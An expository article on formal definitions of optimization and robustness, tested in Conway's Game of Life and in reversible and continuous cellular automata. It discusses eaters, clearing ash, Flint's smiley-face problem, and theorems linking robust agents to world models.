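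## How well the Game of Life serves as a test world, and what followed

The response to Krakovna and Kumar's post was short, friendly and mostly technical. Harris found the idea of using a deterministic system as a testing ground "very promising". Altair felt "very on-board with this research aesthetic", then listed small mistakes in the notation. Krakovna thanked Altair and asked whether the definitions had been useful in Altair's work. In May 2022, DeepMind linked to *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* in a job advertisement for its alignment teams.

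A participant asked whether Life enthusiasts had studied robustness, since they seemed mostly to build patterns that sit alone on the board. Cunningham, who follows that community's work, replied that patterns in Life are generally not robust. Almost any change typically makes a pattern explode and leave *ash*, a random scatter of small still lifes and oscillators, along with a few escaping gliders.

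### How fragile Life patterns are

The exceptions are narrow. Eater 2, which Dave Buckingham found in the 1970s, covers its four lanes because it is symmetrical and can eat objects in two positions, according to *eater2 (2)*, an entry in a Life glossary. It takes longer than the ordinary eater to recover after eating each object. Cunningham also described the Highway Robber, which eats gliders on a lane at its edge and does not affect the next lane. Someone could therefore build a wall by staggering several of them, but the wall would fail if two gliders arrived too close together on one lane.

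A glider moves at the fastest speed at which any pattern in Life can spread into empty space, one cell every two steps, counting horizontal and vertical distance together. It therefore survives anything that happens far enough behind it. If the target is "this glider is still flying" and C contains every context whose live cells all lie well behind the glider, the glider is robust within a far more varied set of contexts than any known eater. In their table of analogies, Krakovna and Kumar classify the glider as a non-optimizer, like a satellite.

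Cunningham called it an open problem whether any pattern (presumably a nonempty one, since the empty board trivially does) recovers from the toggling of any single cell. LifeWiki's *Problem*, a running list of questions about Life, doesn't include this one, but it lists two closely related questions as open. One is whether a finite pattern can destroy any single glider, from any direction and on any lane, and then continue unaffected. The other, which Conway posed in 1972, is whether a finite pattern can have a central cell that never changes, whatever surrounds the pattern. This amounts to asking for robustness when C contains every possible context. Making the pattern bigger only delays outside influence, which spreads by at most one cell per step, so a margin of 1,000 cells protects the center for 1,000 steps.

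Enthusiasts have also considered disposable shields. A 2008 list of problems, reproduced in hobbyprogrammer77's forum thread *Unsolved life problems* (2013), includes the question of whether there is a still life that any single glider could annihilate, which would make it useful for protecting whatever is behind it. The list also includes the problem of proving that any stable pattern can be completely erased by some sequence of gliders. If that is true, no still life can be robust for its own lasting survival when C contains every possible glider attack.

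Krakovna and Kumar asked for results that would rule out certain combinations of contexts and targets, and one already exists. LifeWiki credits Ilkka Törmä and Ville Salo with showing in 2022 that some stable configuration has only itself as a possible predecessor, ignoring stray cells that die out some distance away. If that configuration is on the board at step 100, it was there at step 99, and so on back to the start, so no machine can build it. Even a constructor that someone could retarget to build many other things would therefore fail at this goal in every context, unless the person retargeting it drew the configuration on the board by hand.

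### Clearing the debris

In May, five months before Krakovna and Kumar's post, Flint (2021) asked a much more ambitious question in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*. Someone chooses the contents of a square in one corner of a board. The board has 10³⁰ cells on each side and the square has 10²⁰, so the square covers one part in 10²⁰ of the area. The rest of the board is filled at random, and the person choosing can't see it. Is there a choice that makes the whole board look like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps?

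In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, the corner is p, the random fillings of the rest of the board are C, and P is the set of boards that look like the face. Flint requires only approximate success. The corner has 2 to the power 10⁴⁰ possible patterns and the whole board has 2 to the power 10⁶⁰ possible states, so for any given surroundings most final boards are out of reach. Richard Kennaway also showed that no pattern can succeed in every context. If the opposite corner holds the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees and the rest of the board is empty, the board stays symmetrical under that rotation forever, so it can never show a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Flint therefore changed the question to require success for at least 99% of the random fillings. Under Krakovna and Kumar's definition, however, one bad context in C is enough for a pattern to fail. A version that assigned probabilities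 to the contexts would suit large, messy sets better.

The random region would soon settle into ash. Cunningham thought it unlikely to contain a rival machine, because a particular arrangement of n cells has one chance in 2ⁿ of appearing at any given place. On a board of 10⁶⁰ cells, one can expect to find any particular arrangement of up to about 199 cells, roughly a 14-by-14 square, which is very little room for a rival machine. The hard part is clearing the ash to make space for the face.

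Enthusiasts had been trying this for years. In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, a user called itaibn reported experiments from around the start of 2015 in which gliders fired one at a time cut a narrow path through ash. Firing a glider every 200 or 1,000 steps seemed to work, but firing one every 30 or 100 steps did not. Some of the paths reached 10,000 cells. With a glider every 200 steps, extending the path by one cell took about 20 gliders, or roughly 4,000 steps. Even at that rate, a path could cross Flint's board long before the deadline. But itaibn ran no statistical tests, and some common objects in the ash absorb the gliders and block the path. An attempt to widen the path by alternating between two lanes also failed. Cunningham tried twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it made, but got a growing "stalagmite of ash". Another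 commenter, JenniferRM, had seen the same thing with glider guns.

One reader of a newsletter summary thought the task was impossible because a machine must identify a piece of ash before taking it apart, and can only identify it by hitting it with something, which makes the ash change and grow. Observing things is also harder in Life than in the real world because no signal sent through empty space can overtake a glider. A pattern therefore can't get advance warning of a glider that way, although signals can travel faster along specially built wires.

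A machine that copies itself would not need a perfect method. Dave Greene, a Life enthusiast, suggested in January 2009 that a replicator with a better-than-even chance of copying itself into ash might eventually dominate an infinite board. Cunningham sketched a version for Krakovna and Kumar in which each copy builds walls of ash between itself and its offspring. If a copy hits something it can't handle, it explodes, with luck destroying the obstacle too, and a copy from behind replaces it. Each copy could track its distance from the first, so that the colony stops growing at a fixed size. The colony would then be robust even though each machine was fragile. P could describe this only if it allowed any copy to stand in for any other.

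Greene reported in the discussion of Flint's post that by October 2021 a workable method of clearing space looked much more likely than a year earlier. The method was not yet entirely proven, but Greene thought it might even let a very slow smiley-face builder succeed more than 99% of the time. Altair credited Flint's post with prompting some of this engineering, and another reader, Raemon, asked whether the enthusiasts would have done it anyway. Greene's 2009 proposal and itaibn's experiments show at least that the idea didn't start with Flint.

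### What changes when a world cannot erase

Paul Christiano suggested asking Flint's question in a world closer to real physics, with a reversible rule and a conserved quantity such as energy. A rule is *reversible* if every state has exactly one predecessor, so one can always run it backwards. Altair (2022) made a fuller case in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*. In Life, unlike the real world, objects often disappear, most collisions destroy both objects, and two different boards can lead to the same next board. Altair thinks a reversible rule would fix most of these faults together. Some reversible rules also conserve the number of live cells, so structures cannot vanish entirely.

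Altair's examples include Critters, which Cunningham had already mentioned to Christiano. Critters divides the board into two-by-two squares and shifts the division diagonally by one cell at each step. A square with exactly two live cells stays as it is. In any other square, every cell switches between live and dead, and if three cells were alive, the square also rotates 180 degrees. No two arrangements of a square give the same result, so the rule is reversible.

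Krakovna and Kumar's definitions work very differently under a reversible rule. Such a rule never takes two different boards to the same board, so each step only shuffles the possible states of a finite board. A million different starting boards are still a million different boards at every later step, and they can't all be inside a target set of a thousand boards at once. Altair adds that every run on a finite board must eventually loop back to its start. If a run stays in the target from some step on, it will pass through its starting board again while it is there, so it must have been in the target all along and can't permanently gain a property it lacked at the start.

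Krakovna and Kumar require a run only to *achieve* its target, which has the opposite problem. The hand of a clock with twelve positions follows a reversible rule and reaches twelve from every position. If the starting positions are treated as contexts, the hand is robust for the single-state target "twelve" within the largest possible C, even though it then moves straight on to one. In Life, the choice between achieving and fixing a target mattered only in certain cases. In a finite reversible world, requiring only achievement makes the clock a perfect optimizer, while requiring fixing rules out anything that starts outside its target, because nothing can move in and stay there.

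The eater succeeds in Life because Life erases information. Once the eater has recovered, nothing on the board shows whether or when a glider arrived. Under a reversible rule, 1,024 possible starting distances for the glider must lead to 1,024 different later boards, so the differences have to remain as changes in the eater or as debris. Altair gives a similar argument for two colliding spaceships. If no live cells ever left the area of the collision, what remained would have to loop back through its own past, which is impossible because in that past the spaceships were arriving from outside. An eater in Critters could therefore not end up alone on the board after such a collision. At best it could stay in place and send the debris away, which requires an infinite board, or at least plenty of empty space.

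The argument also applies to Flint's ball in a valley, because real physics appears to be very nearly reversible. The ball stops at the bottom because friction turns its energy into heat in the ground. If the state of every molecule is counted, there are at least as many possible end states as starting states, and the target is small only if one ignores the heat. Applying Flint's definition therefore requires deciding which details of a state to count, which is easy to miss in Life because it has no heat.

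Ben, a commenter on Flint's post, explained that an AI in a reversible world can bring an unknown region into a known state only by scrambling something that was in a known state. The AI therefore needs fuel, and it usually can't use the same material as both the fuel and the thing it arranges. Christiano likewise concluded that Flint's task is impossible on average in a reversible world, and that success requires some assumption about the surroundings, such as that they are sparse. Altair pointed out that Life is easier than a reversible world in one respect, because disorder can decrease everywhere at once, and took this as a good reason to think that a machine for clearing ash is possible.

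A reversible grid still differs from physics. One reader of Altair's post also wanted relativity, so that any object could travel at different speeds, and doubted that a grid allows it. Another recommended *continuous* automata such as Lenia, in which cells take intermediate values and change smoothly, and thought they seemed to support much more robust patterns. These automata can also be differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change to the setup would affect the outcome and adjust the setup accordingly.

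The reader's example, *Learning Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata*, used this method to find Lenia patterns that keep moving and hold together when they run into obstacles. These patterns are the nearest thing to Krakovna and Kumar's hypothetical "mobile eater", although they get past obstacles instead of consuming them. However, the search adjusted the rules of the world as well as the starting pattern, so the patterns' robustness comes partly from the rules. Krakovna and Kumar keep the rules fixed and vary only what is on the board.

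### Does robustness require an agent?

Krakovna and Kumar left open whether a pattern has to be "agent-like", for example by doing something like perception, to be robust in some classes of contexts. Flint had already proposed an answer for the extreme case with the "AI hypothesis", which says that any pattern able to arrange a region much larger than itself into a chosen simple shape must do so by perception, cognition and action recognizably like an AI's.

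The commenter itaibn0, who had started the forum thread on clearing ash, disagreed. A smiley-face builder might need very little intelligence to run, even if designing it might take a great deal. The random fillings differ in detail but all settle into ash that is statistically the same everywhere, so a procedure that can clear it should work across the whole board. The real universe has stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence helps in coping with that variety. Another reader objected that the rules of Life and the odds for each starting board are known in advance, so a solution would have nothing to learn.

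This seems a strong objection, and it also shows that the size of C is the wrong measure of whether a pattern needs perception. A fleeing glider survives in infinitely many contexts, which can be arbitrarily messy, but flying straight is the right response to all of them. If perception is ever necessary, it will be where different contexts require different responses and the pattern has to detect which one it is in.

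Two theorems about more conventional agents make part of this precise. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions. They assume that no single decision is best in every version of the environment, which excludes cases like the fleeing glider. They also assume that the decision affects the agent's performance but not the other relevant variables.

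Richens and colleagues dropped that last restriction in *General agents contain world models* (2025), which deals with goals that take many steps. If an agent can achieve a broad enough range of these goals with a limited failure rate, the probability that an action leads from one state to another can be estimated from its choices, and more precisely when the goals are longer. The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can observe them fully. An agent whose goals extend only to the next step doesn't need a model of these probabilities.

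Both theorems assume an agent that has defined inputs and chooses from defined actions, so they rely on the boundary between agent and environment that Krakovna and Kumar gave up. To apply them to a pattern in Life, someone would first have to say which cells are its sensors and which events count as its choices. The theorems make a positive answer to Krakovna and Kumar's question more plausible for varied contexts, but they don't prove it for embedded patterns.

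### What the exact definitions were good for

Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, still sees no agreement on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively. Dovetail's *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose states move up a given ordering. It treats robustness and retargetability as ways to measure an optimizer's strength, if the optimizer can be located in a particular region. Krakovna and Kumar instead choose the region by hand, with a mask, and use robustness to help decide whether the pattern in it is optimizing.

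The hard cases in Dovetail's *Defining optimization* are familiar from Life. One can describe any history as aiming at its actual outcome, much as the block's minimal properties formally look like goals. The hard cases also include the bottle cap and systems that eventually spread out over all their possible states, where optimization can only be temporary, as it is for the clock hand. Simple attractors, such as the ball in a valley, meet most definitions though they are unimpressive. Dovetail accepts this and treats agents as a more interesting class of optimizers, which is reasonable but shifts the difficulty to defining an agent.

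The best argument for Krakovna and Kumar's method is that it quickly exposed mistakes, such as those about the eater and the empty board. Nobody could settle the arguments about bottle caps and satellites this way, because Flint's prose definition left readers to decide the size of the basin and the target.

The argument against the method is that Life leaves out too much. It has no conserved matter and no heat, almost everything in it breaks when slightly disturbed, and all the patterns Krakovna and Kumar worked through are so simple that hardly anyone would call them agents. A definition can handle blocks, eaters and guns correctly and still miss whatever makes a capable AI system dangerous.

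Much of this criticism applies more to Life than to the definitions, which need only a deterministic world that moves in steps and a way to insert one state into another. They apply unchanged to Critters, where the difference between achieving and fixing is crucial. That is a good reason to try such definitions in several toy worlds with different faults. Doing so doesn't answer the complaint that the examples are simple. Answering it would require a pattern that people recognize as an agent before they apply the definition.

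Krakovna did not expect quick results from this kind of work. In 2022, some researchers hoped to get AI systems to report honestly what they know without first defining terms such as "honesty" and "agency". Krakovna was somewhat pessimistic about this approach but hoped to be wrong, "since foundational progress is pretty hard".
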